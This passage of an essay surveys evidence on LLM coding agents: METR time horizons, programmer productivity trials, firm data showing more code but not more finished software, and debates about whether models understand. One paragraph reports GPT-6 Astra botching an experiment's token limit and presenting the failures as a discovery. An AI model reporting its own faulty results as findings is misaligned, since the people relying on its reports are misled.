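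METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work, which often involves other people and goals that no program can score. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether resources are limited or the surroundings change while the agent works. Agents did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they were improving about equally fast on both. METR later found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the result as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

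Cotra points out that a bug that takes an hour to fix is hard to divide among several people, but most projects that take months consist of smaller pieces. Agents have written a web browser and a C compiler from exact specifications, work that would take a person weeks or months. If one agent can divide a project into 80-hour tasks and others can reliably do them, agents might be able to complete much longer projects. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because deciding how to divide a large project is itself a long task.

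### Much shorter horizons inside the companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) says he thinks the gap between tidy tasks and real work is so large that METR's famous chart is misleading. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use within their own companies. For the same models, the 80% horizon estimated on METR's scale is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

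Naam also estimates that the best models of September 2026 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. He says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would be about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which would be about 9 minutes. By his account, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from the trend.

The exact ratios are doubtful. METR didn't measure the long horizons in this comparison. Naam's figures are converted from Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, and 26.7 hours is well above the point at which METR considered its own measurements unreliable. The larger ratios may also compare one company's best model with another company's internal data.

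Real requests can also fail for reasons unrelated to their length, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. If 15 per cent of requests were impossible, for example because a file was missing, the model would have to succeed on 94 per cent of the possible ones to reach 80 per cent overall. On GPT-5's curve, this would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than five. Impossible requests could therefore explain a fivefold or sixfold gap, but they would have to be more common to explain a 33-fold one.

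The rest of the gap probably comes largely from the messiness that METR describes. Naam credits METR with understanding the problem and trying to fix it. The slow growth inside OpenAI would weaken METR's case more than the short horizons would, because Kwa and colleagues had found that messy tasks improved as fast as tidy ones. Four months at one company is too short to settle this, and similar figures from Anthropic would help.

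Even on Naam's figures, the difference from earlier chatbots is large. A nine-minute horizon at 80 per cent reliability is enough to write many small scripts, and an intent-based assistant couldn't write any of them.

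## Do programmers get more done with it?

Programmers probably get more done with LLMs now, but the gain is much smaller than the increase in code suggests. In trials before 2026, the effect of using an LLM ranged from cutting task time by more than half to lengthening it by a fifth, depending on the people and the work. Newer agents have greatly increased how much code programmers write, but the amount of finished software has grown far less.

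A skilled programmer might finish a task sooner by hand than by instructing an agent and checking its work, even if the agent can do the task alone.

### Before Copilot

Xu, Vasilescu and Neubig (2021), in *In-IDE Code Generation from Natural Language*, tested a tool from just before LLMs reached programmers. The tool, a plug-in for a code editor, turned short English requests into Python. If a programmer typed "reverse a list x", it offered up to seven snippets written by a neural network and seven copied from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The network, which was not an LLM, was trained on questions and answers from that site and on software documentation.

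Thirty-one people did up to eight tasks each, half of the tasks with the plug-in, and could search the web throughout. A typical task was to draw a chart of shampoo sales, and most took 15 to 40 minutes. People took 16 seconds longer on average with the plug-in and scored 0.44 points higher out of 10. Neither difference was statistically significant. The true effect on time could have been anything from about six minutes saved to nearly seven minutes lost, so the trial could have missed a useful improvement.

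Most participants liked the plug-in, but the results exclude another eight people who never used it, even though the researchers had told them to.

Part of the problem was what users typed. One of the researchers, an experienced Python programmer, tried to write the code for 50 requests. The researcher could do this for 20 from the request alone, and for 34 after also seeing the file the user was working on, which the plug-in's network couldn't access.

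### Copilot in two experiments

GitHub Copilot, which originally ran on Codex, uses the code already in the file and can suggest whole blocks. In *Expectation vs. Experience*, Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022) compared it with IntelliSense, an ordinary autocompletion tool that lists valid choices for the next word or symbol. They borrowed three tasks from Xu and colleagues. Twenty-four people, nearly all students, did one task with each tool, with 20 minutes for each.

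The 24 participants failed five tasks with Copilot and two with IntelliSense. The tasks they finished took about nine minutes each with Copilot and ten with IntelliSense. Neither difference was statistically significant, but 19 participants preferred Copilot.

Results with Copilot varied more than the averages show. The easiest task was to remove two columns from a data file. Two people finished it in under two minutes with Copilot, faster than anyone did with IntelliSense, but another took more than 20. In three of the five failures, Copilot had written incorrect code and the user got stuck trying to fix it. Twelve participants said its code was hard to understand and change.

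Copilot did far better in Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues' *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). The researchers, most of whom worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. They randomly gave 45 of them Copilot and let the other 50 use anything else, including web search. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the other group took 161.

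That is a 55.8 per cent reduction in time, so the Copilot group worked more than twice as fast. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 21 to 89 per cent, so the real saving could be much smaller or larger. The averages leave out about a quarter of the participants, who never finished.

The web server task suited Copilot well. It came with twelve automatic tests that participants could see, so they could quickly check whether a suggestion worked. They also earned more for finishing faster, and nobody would have to maintain the result. Vaithilingam and colleagues studied only 24 people, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but their participants also had to work out what was wrong with code they hadn't written, which good tests make easier.

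### Ordinary work at companies

A set task is easy to time but may not resemble a programmer's job. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three experiments in which companies gave an AI code-completion tool to a random subset of their programmers. Among the 4,867 programmers, those who used the tool completed 26 per cent more tasks. If they worked the same hours, each task took about 21 per cent less time.

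The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the increase in completed tasks could plausibly be from 6 to 46 per cent. Less experienced programmers were more likely to use the tool and also gained more from it. This makes sense if an LLM mostly supplies what experienced programmers already know.

Counting completed tasks can overstate how much AI helps, because people using it may split their work into smaller pieces and complete more tasks without getting more done. Timing a fixed task doesn't have this problem, and METR designed its trial of experienced programmers to avoid it.

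### Slower on their own projects

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour and ran the trial like this:

1. Each programmer listed real work that the project needed, such as bugs to fix, in pieces of two hours or less.
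2. They predicted how long each piece would take with and without AI.
3. The researchers then randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI for it.
4. The programmer did the work, usually recording the screen, and submitted it to the project for review.
5. They reported the total time, including any changes the reviewer had asked for.

The programmers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI on it, so they couldn't make the AI tasks smaller. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

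The programmers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, and the tasks done with AI took 19 per cent longer. The table shows how long a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take with it, and how long people expected it to take.

| Estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' own estimate afterwards | 80 |
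| Measured time | 119 |

The confidence interval for the measured time runs from 102 to 139 minutes. The result is only just distinguishable from no effect, but it is far from what anyone predicted.

The programmers could choose not to use AI. If they had used it only when it saved time, it could not have slowed them down on average. Either they often used it on tasks where they wrongly expected it to save time, or they accepted some delay because it made the work easier. Becker and colleagues found good evidence that overoptimism contributed, and mixed evidence that the programmers were trading speed for ease.

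In the screen recordings, people using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

The setting was also hard for an LLM. Programmers lost more time on tasks they knew well, and they complained that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take people who are new to a project. In a small comparison by METR, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If that ratio applied here, a task that took one of these programmers two hours would count as 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale, far beyond Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about an hour.

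Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to all programmers. They think AI could have sped people up a lot on small new projects or unfamiliar code. They also looked for flaws in the trial, such as cheating and lack of practice with Cursor, and found these unlikely to explain the slowdown.

### Why it felt faster

The programmers forecast reasonably well how long each task would take, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they were wrong about whether AI would help, and months of using it barely changed their minds.

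One plausible explanation is that they judged speed by effort. Some said that working with AI was less tiring, and an hour of reading suggestions may feel shorter than an hour of solving problems. But participants in the web-server trial guessed that Copilot had increased their productivity by 35 per cent, well below the measured effect. Programmers' own estimates seem to be unreliable, and can be too high or too low.

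METR later asked 349 technical workers, mostly programmers, researchers and academics, how much AI helped them in early 2026. The median answer was that it made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Someone might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but the dashboard may not matter much to the project.

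Respondents also estimated how AI had affected their work back in March 2025, and the median answer was that it had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable. March 2025 was in the middle of the trial in which AI slowed programmers down. The two results could both be true, since the survey and the trial covered mostly different people doing different work, but METR suspects the survey answers are too high. It looked closely at seven people who had given at least two answers of ten times or more. Two had public work METR could inspect, and it was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

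Records of what people did are more informative than their impressions, but they have a similar problem. In January 2026, METR used seven staff members' logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and estimated that the same tasks would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. The note's author treats these figures as a rough upper limit, because people give an agent the jobs it is good at and might not have done some of those jobs at all without it.

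### The follow-up that broke down

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results the following February in Becker, Rush and colleagues' *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Ten programmers from the first trial and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning programmers took an estimated 18 per cent less time (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The new ones took an estimated 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

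Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complains that people were wrongly quoting this as proof of an 18 per cent boost. Neither result was statistically significant, and METR itself calls the data unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to participate, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who took part said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI.

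One participant told METR about avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. A programmer might have nine tasks that take two hours either way and a tenth like the ones this participant avoided. All ten would take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47 per cent. If the programmer withheld the tenth task from the trial, the trial would show no saving.

The trial therefore probably underestimates how much AI helps. METR believes that AI was speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but can't say how much more. It thinks that withholding affected only a minority of tasks and people, so the real effect may not be far from the estimates. The example of the 20-hour task overstates the benefit if nobody would have done that task before AI.

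Other problems affected the tasks that people did submit. One programmer didn't finish any of the tasks that had to be done without AI. If people give up on the hardest tasks when they can't use AI, the tasks they do finish make working without AI look faster than it is. Other programmers worked on something else while an agent was running, and couldn't say how much time the first task had taken. Some said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, so the times weren't quite comparable.

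### What does refusing to work without AI show?

Turning down paid work is stronger evidence than a good rating in a survey, because the programmers give up money. They could have earned $50 an hour for work they had chosen themselves, only half of which they would have had to do without AI. But METR had paid $150 an hour in the first trial, and it thinks the pay cut also discouraged people from taking part.

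People who refuse to work without the tool expect to be worse off without it, but their refusal doesn't show that they would be slower. The programmers in the first trial also thought AI was helping. One participant in the second compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Many people would still prefer a taxi when bad traffic makes it slower than walking. People who have stopped practising a skill may also dislike going back to it, even if the new method was never much faster.

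Earlier chatbots don't seem to have had this effect on programmers. Xu and colleagues had the opposite problem, because some participants wouldn't use the plug-in when told to. ELIZA's users could become attached to it, but there are no reports of anyone refusing to work without it.

MSRBot, an older tool, made looking things up in a project about six times as fast, a bigger speed-up than Copilot's in the web-server trial. But it did nothing else, so a programmer who lost it could still do most of their work. An LLM can help with so many parts of the job that giving it up changes most of the working day. Programmers' refusals to work without LLMs are therefore some evidence that these tools have a wider range of uses. They don't prove that LLMs are a new kind of tool, since many programmers would presumably also refuse to work without a search engine.

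METR is considering running shorter trials and paying more, so that fewer people refuse to take part. It could also set the tasks itself, so that nobody can withhold the ones that suit AI, or assign each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI. Assigning people this way would also stop them from choosing tasks strategically, but even more of them might refuse, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. METR also plans to use questionnaires, records of ordinary work and tests of agents working alone, none of which require anyone to give up AI.

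Trials without AI may also become too expensive. At $50 an hour, METR would pay somebody $1,000 to do the 20-hour task without AI and $100 to do it with AI. That difference will grow as agents take on longer tasks.

### More code, but not much more software

Even a perfect trial of individual programmers wouldn't show whether their companies produce more. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares firms that had adopted AI tools with firms that hadn't yet. It covers 718 firms and uses records of about 300 million events, such as code changes, completed tasks and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026. As an invented example, if code output grew by 40 per cent at the adopters and 10 per cent at the others over the same months, the study would attribute the extra 30 percentage points to AI. This assumes that the two groups would have grown at the same rate without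 it.

| Measure | AI assistants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Tasks and projects finished | No significant change | No significant change |

All the increases for agents were statistically significant, but for assistants only the increase in commits was. The estimates for finished work were slightly positive, and for agents the data rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent. Chen and Stratton also checked whether firms were finishing bigger tasks rather than more tasks, and found no sign that they were.

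Much of the extra code got held up in review. At most software companies, another programmer reads a change before it becomes part of the product. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. Even if each review took the same time as before, reviewing 23 per cent more changes would take 23 per cent more hours.

These figures are averages for whole firms, including people who never used the tools, so the effect on an active user could be much larger. The data also can't rule out a 10 per cent increase in output, which would be worth a lot of money to a large company.

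*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed individual users instead. It matched more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub with similar programmers from a year earlier to estimate the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work independently.

| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
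| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A release is a version of the software that its developers publish for people to use. Most of the seventeenfold increase in code is not reflected in the number of releases, though each release could contain more than it used to.

Programmers may adopt a new tool just as they start a big project, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. Demirer and colleagues tried to limit this by matching programmers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks, and by running the same analysis on programming tools that don't use AI. But nobody assigned the tools at random, so their estimates are less reliable than those from a randomized trial.

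### How a bottleneck limits the gain

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. A simplified version for one stage is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is the stage's output, X is the amount of code coming in and H is the human effort available to review and finish it. The exponent of −3 corresponds to their estimate of how poorly one can replace the other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). The equal weights of one half are only for illustration.

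If X and H both start at 1, so does Y. Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26 per cent, and even an unlimited amount would raise it barely further. Doubling both X and H doubles output. In this model, a company with very good coding agents gains more from speeding up review than from getting more code.

The same limit follows from how programmers spend their time. Dubach cites an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that writing and testing code takes up about 25 to 35 per cent of software development. If it takes 30 per cent and AI makes it instant, the whole process still takes 70 per cent as long as before.

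Engineers describe similar problems. O'Reilly cites data from CircleCI, a company that runs automatic tests on new code. The data show a lot of activity in the separate copies where programmers try out changes, but flat or falling activity in the main version of the code. Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slowed the team down any more, but checking, review and security did.

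A product can also end up with few users. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. Many of the extra apps may not be very good, or people may not have found them yet. Total use might also stay flat even if the apps were excellent, because people have limited time for apps.

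### Is the tool weak, or is the next step slow?

A weak tool and a slow review process can both leave a company with little to show for its AI, but the time spent at each stage helps tell them apart. If the tool is weak, writing the code takes about as long as before. METR found this in early 2025, when programmers in its study spent so long prompting and correcting the AI that they lost time before anyone reviewed their work. If review is the problem, programmers finish code sooner but it then waits to be reviewed. Chen and Stratton's findings on agents fit this second pattern.

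The two explanations overlap when the AI's code is worse than a person's. Reviewers then have more to read, and each change also takes longer to fix. Chen and Stratton's finding that reviewers sent back a larger share of changes suggests that this happened, and that reviewers didn't cause the whole delay. But agents may also have submitted larger changes, or reviewers may have become stricter with code they knew came from an AI. A company could find out by timing reviews of changes similar in size and purpose, without telling reviewers which came from an agent.

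There is little evidence about how AI affects code quality. Jellyfish, the company that supplied Chen and Stratton's data, said an early version of their study showed that quality didn't seem to be declining. The August version is less reassuring because it found extra comments and revisions. In METR's first trial, the quality of the submitted work was similar with and without AI, but those programmers knew their projects thoroughly and corrected the AI's code before anyone else saw it.

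The effect on maintenance is even harder to judge, because agents only became common in 2025 and code that passes review may still be difficult to change three years later. If the extra code is hard to maintain, the modest gains in finished software could shrink, but better agents might make old code easier to maintain.

Some of the largest claims come from AI companies. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Merged code has passed whatever review the company requires, so this is better evidence than a count of all the code agents write. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents must have at least doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, if each line is worth as much as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. The assumption about the value of each line is doubtful because so little of the extra code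 on GitHub led to releases.

Epoch AI studied the work of 41 people who build Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and estimated how long each day's work would take an engineer without AI. The share of working days with an estimate of at least 12 hours rose from 7 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to 25 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. This suggests a real and growing speed-up, though Epoch AI notes that it did not compare them with engineers working without AI.

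Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) found the same gap between starting work and finishing it in a randomised trial with people who write code for research. Researchers gave Claude Code to 400 social scientists who hadn't used coding agents before. Over six months, they started 14 per cent more data-based projects than a control group, but didn't submit or post more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper. Access also raised the share of people using AI for analysis only modestly, to 42 per cent, compared with 35 per cent of the control group.

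All these measures miss software that people write only for themselves. Someone who gets an agent to write a script for renaming holiday photos doesn't submit it for review, publish a release or put it in an app store. They can look in the folder to see whether it worked. If they couldn't have written the script themselves, they also can't compare the time it took with how long writing one used to take them.

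## If a model does not understand, should that show in its work?

A user can check whether a model's script for renaming photographs works without knowing what the model understood. A sceptic might object that the model succeeds only on requests much like those in its training text, just as a pupil who has memorised last year's exam answers does well until the questions change. If LLMs only reproduce patterns, they should fail on new requests, and then understanding would matter to anyone choosing a tool.

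This is a good objection because it predicts where LLMs will fail, and early models did fail in roughly that way. The best models of late 2026 solve many unfamiliar problems but still fall short of skilled people on work that takes judgement. A lack of understanding may be part of the reason. Another may be that developers can train models much more easily on work that a computer can check.

### The octopus

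Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language, meaning the words themselves, can't learn what they mean. (NLU stands for natural-language understanding.) For Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, both computational linguists, meaning is a link between words and something outside language, such as a real coconut or what a speaker wants. Their thought experiment goes like this:

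1. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other text messages through an undersea cable.
2. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and can't visit the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies.
3. O cuts B off and answers A in B's place. A doesn't notice for a while.
4. A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. O has no experience of coconuts or catapults, so it can only send a vague reply of the sort B often sent.
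5. An angry bear attacks A, who has some sticks and asks how to use them. O doesn't know what bears or sticks are and can't help, so A discovers the fraud.

Searle's Chinese room gives perfect answers, but Bender and Koller expected their octopus, O, to eventually reveal that it didn't understand. They thought that to avoid this, O would need to memorise infinitely many messages and replies, because people constantly have new things to say about a changing world.

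That doesn't follow if O can find general rules, like the formula in EQUATION. Researchers can test whether text contains enough information for a system to find such rules. If it doesn't, an LLM should respond to an unfamiliar request much as ELIZA did, with a remark that would fit almost anything.

### Bears, sticks and three plus five

Bender and Koller tried the bear request on GPT-2 in December 2019. In their prompt, a man named Robinson is running from a bear, carrying only some sticks, and a survivalist is about to give him advice. They printed the first five continuations, none of which would have helped. In one, the survivalist recommended punching the bear with a stick, running to the store until the bear had gone, and then giving her all the sticks. In another, Robinson was to strap the sticks to his chest and run.

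They also had GPT-2 continue "Three plus five equals" five times. It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They argued that no "pure" language model, meaning one trained only on text, could solve the problem.

This prediction soon failed. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay about the argument, the blogger Gwern Branwen gave several of the prompts to GPT-3. It got the arithmetic right and, after some coaxing, produced reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Later models can do much harder mathematics. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 98 per cent on the fourth and hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics.

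The bear advice is weaker evidence than the arithmetic. National parks publish instructions for dealing with bears, so a model could repeat them without working anything out. Branwen also had to adjust the prompt, which A would not have had time to do.

But GPT-2's failures were weak evidence too. Its developers had trained it to continue web pages, and in a story the words "three plus five equals" might well come before a child's wrong answer. *To Dissect an Octopus* gives a similar example with BERT, an earlier network that fills in missing words. BERT's top suggestions for completing "A robin is not a" were "robin" and "bird". Its training rewarded likely words, whether or not they made the sentence true, so a false completion doesn't show that it couldn't tell true sentences from false ones.

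A request that nobody has written about would make a better test. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard, with a few light-up keys and a knob, into a game console. As far as he could tell, there were no public instructions. The model read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to colour the keys and read the knob, and wrote six playable games on the first try.

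This is one anecdote from a user with early access, and the model could inspect the keyboard's software, whereas O can't inspect anything on the islands. The task is still much closer to the coconut catapult than to the bear, because the model had to deal with an unfamiliar device and a vague, friendly reply would not have produced any games.

### Why good results don't refute the claim about meaning

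Bender and Koller claimed that O would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", but not that it would fail any particular one. Even if a model passes a hundred tests, a more sensitive one may still exist. *To Dissect an Octopus* points out that they meant the bear and the catapult as illustrations of what O's experience lacks, so a model that handles both doesn't refute their claim.

The essay also describes a 2015 panel on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of questions meant to require common sense. Someone asked Leora Morgenstern, who had helped propose it, what to conclude if a statistical system passed. She replied that this would mean the challenge wasn't the test they had thought it was. She was right to be cautious, because later systems scored over 90 per cent on questions that turned out to contain unintended clues. But people who give this answer about every test can't learn anything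 from the results.

Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without matched translations. They write that if such programs became as accurate as those trained on matched translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they then suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. If that is right, a program could translate a letter well enough to be useful without understanding it.

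The octopus argument also applies less directly to current LLMs than to GPT-2, because the newer models learn from more than text. Bender and Koller imagine a model that has read huge amounts of Java code but has never seen what any of it does, and then has to give a program's output. They call this test unfair because the training data lacks the necessary information, and say that this is their point. They accept that photographs, or tests that pair a program's inputs with its outputs, could supply some of it. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks gives models a great deal of this kind of information. The programming successes of 2026 are therefore compatible with the octopus argument, but the argument gives little reason to expect these models to fail.

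Bender kept to her view after ChatGPT came out. Weil (2023), in *You Are Not a Parrot*, quotes her as saying that people have learned to make "machines that can mindlessly generate text" but haven't learned to stop imagining a mind behind them. Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, told Weil that he preferred a broader idea of meaning. He had proposed that a word's meaning is a description of the contexts in which it appears, and on that definition an LLM can obviously learn meaning from text. This part of their disagreement looks like a dispute about the word "meaning", and it doesn't affect whether the six games work.

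### Familiar problems with something changed

If a model solves problems by matching them to familiar ones, an irrelevant change could lead it to a wrong answer. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how researchers at Apple tested this by adding irrelevant facts to simple arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but a model that subtracts the five smaller kiwis would answer 185. All the models did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals.

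This is good evidence that those models relied partly on the usual form of such problems, in which every number matters. Children might make the same mistake for the same reason, so it would help to give them the altered problems too.

Mitchell uses the term "jagged intelligence" for this unevenness. A person who can do advanced mathematics can almost certainly do a child's homework, but we can't safely assume the same of an LLM.

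In 2025, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues described a related problem they called "Potemkin understanding," after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. A few good questions can show whether a person understands a concept, because people tend to misunderstand it in predictable ways. A model may answer those questions correctly and then make mistakes that no person would. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, then correctly judged that it didn't. Someone who wants help with a poem is therefore better off checking the poem itself than relying on how well the model explains rhyme.

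A system can also get the right answers in a way that fails in other settings. Mitchell cites a 2018 paper about a neural network, not an LLM, that judged from photographs whether skin lesions were malignant. It was very accurate, but a ruler in the picture made it more likely to answer "malignant", because doctors had often put rulers beside malignant lesions. In a clinic that never used rulers, the network would probably have missed more cancers. Its usefulness therefore depended heavily on how it reached its answers, which its accuracy on the original photographs did not reveal.

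Memorisation can hide the same kind of weakness. Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. Models still memorise solutions. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that the company, which sells software-security tools, threw out 63 of the model's solutions because the model had recalled the real fixes from its training data. Those fixes might still be useful to a programmer.

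There is also strong evidence that models can handle new cases. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules by trying things. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent. MindStudio notes that OpenAI used extra software to preserve the model's reasoning between steps, while the older models in its comparison worked under less favourable conditions. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, but a system that could only match new problems to old ones should do badly on these games.

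The ARC Prize team, which runs the benchmark, warned that such a score doesn't prove general intelligence, but the result does count against the prediction that LLMs fail whenever a problem is new.

### Work that people have to judge

Mollick thinks the remaining unevenness is now mostly about taste and judgement, and has little to do with simple errors or made-up facts. He asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, but to make it fun and not punishing for the student. The model built a website covering all 35 major works on Auden's list, and Mollick found no major factual errors.

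But the first version was a dull fifteen-week course with tests. After he complained, the model made a children's game about ringing bells. It also explained why the rhythm or wording of a poem mattered without considering what Auden had said about it. Each correction took the model minutes, but it hadn't noticed any of these problems itself. Mollick wonders whether they came from a difference in taste, an unclear request or a weakness in the AI. An unclear request doesn't seem to be the full explanation, since he had asked for something fun and got tests. He estimates that people would have needed months to build the finished site, so the model saved a lot of work even though someone had to tell it what was wrong.

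Epoch AI's own work covers a wider range of tasks, and none of the models that Hong tested on it met the standard for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes what went wrong in an earlier round, in October 2026. That round had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if an employee had handed it in.

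GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about what the models could do. This mistake is especially relevant to the sceptic's argument because a researcher who understood the experiment well should have suspected the limit first. People also mistake faulty equipment for a discovery, and one case can't show that models do it more often, but a manager who relied on the model's report would have drawn a false conclusion.

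Hong and colleagues note that the models may have scored 65 per cent by meeting mainly the easier criteria. They could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. The score therefore doesn't mean that models can do two-thirds of Epoch's work.

However, Epoch left out a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once models can do them will keep showing failure, even if models take over more and more of the work.

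METR found a similar weakness when Kinniment and colleagues included tasks requiring judgement in their November 2026 update. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. We can't tell from this how close they came to being useful, because a design could contain a good idea and still not be worth using. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

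Earlier chatbots could not have attempted most of this work. Epoch and METR compared LLMs with skilled professionals, so the results show how far LLMs fall short of that standard. The results don't suggest that LLMs are close to earlier chatbots in ability.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports that dozens of agents, under one researcher, wrote the proof in 11 days. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents' achievement was to spell out an extremely long argument in enough detail for a computer to check every step.

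A much smaller example shows how the checking works. Suppose a model has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even:

1. The definition says that a number is even if it equals 2k for some whole number k.
2. The model writes the two given numbers as 2m and 2n, and has to supply a k for their sum.
3. It supplies k = m + n.
4. The proof checker confirms, using the rules of algebra, that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), and accepts the proof.

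If the model had supplied k = mn, the checker would have rejected it. The checker's result doesn't depend on whether the model understood evenness, copied the step from a textbook or guessed. So someone who thinks Anthropic's agents understood none of their proof can still rely on it.

A person still has to confirm that the formal statement at the top is Fermat's theorem, because a correct proof of the wrong statement would also pass. But reading one statement carefully takes far less time than reading the whole proof. The checker also doesn't assess whether a theorem is worth proving, which is a matter of judgement.

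Quick automatic checking makes even an unreliable model useful, as with Codex and its unit tests. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in 1 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent. With 300 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, and a computer can check them all and discard the failures. If the model were writing research plans instead, and an expert needed 20 minutes to judge each one, judging 300 would take 100 hours.

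### Two explanations for the gap

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its abilities. Newsroom America reported that Kapoor was not surprised by METR's results and welcomed the move towards more creative tests.

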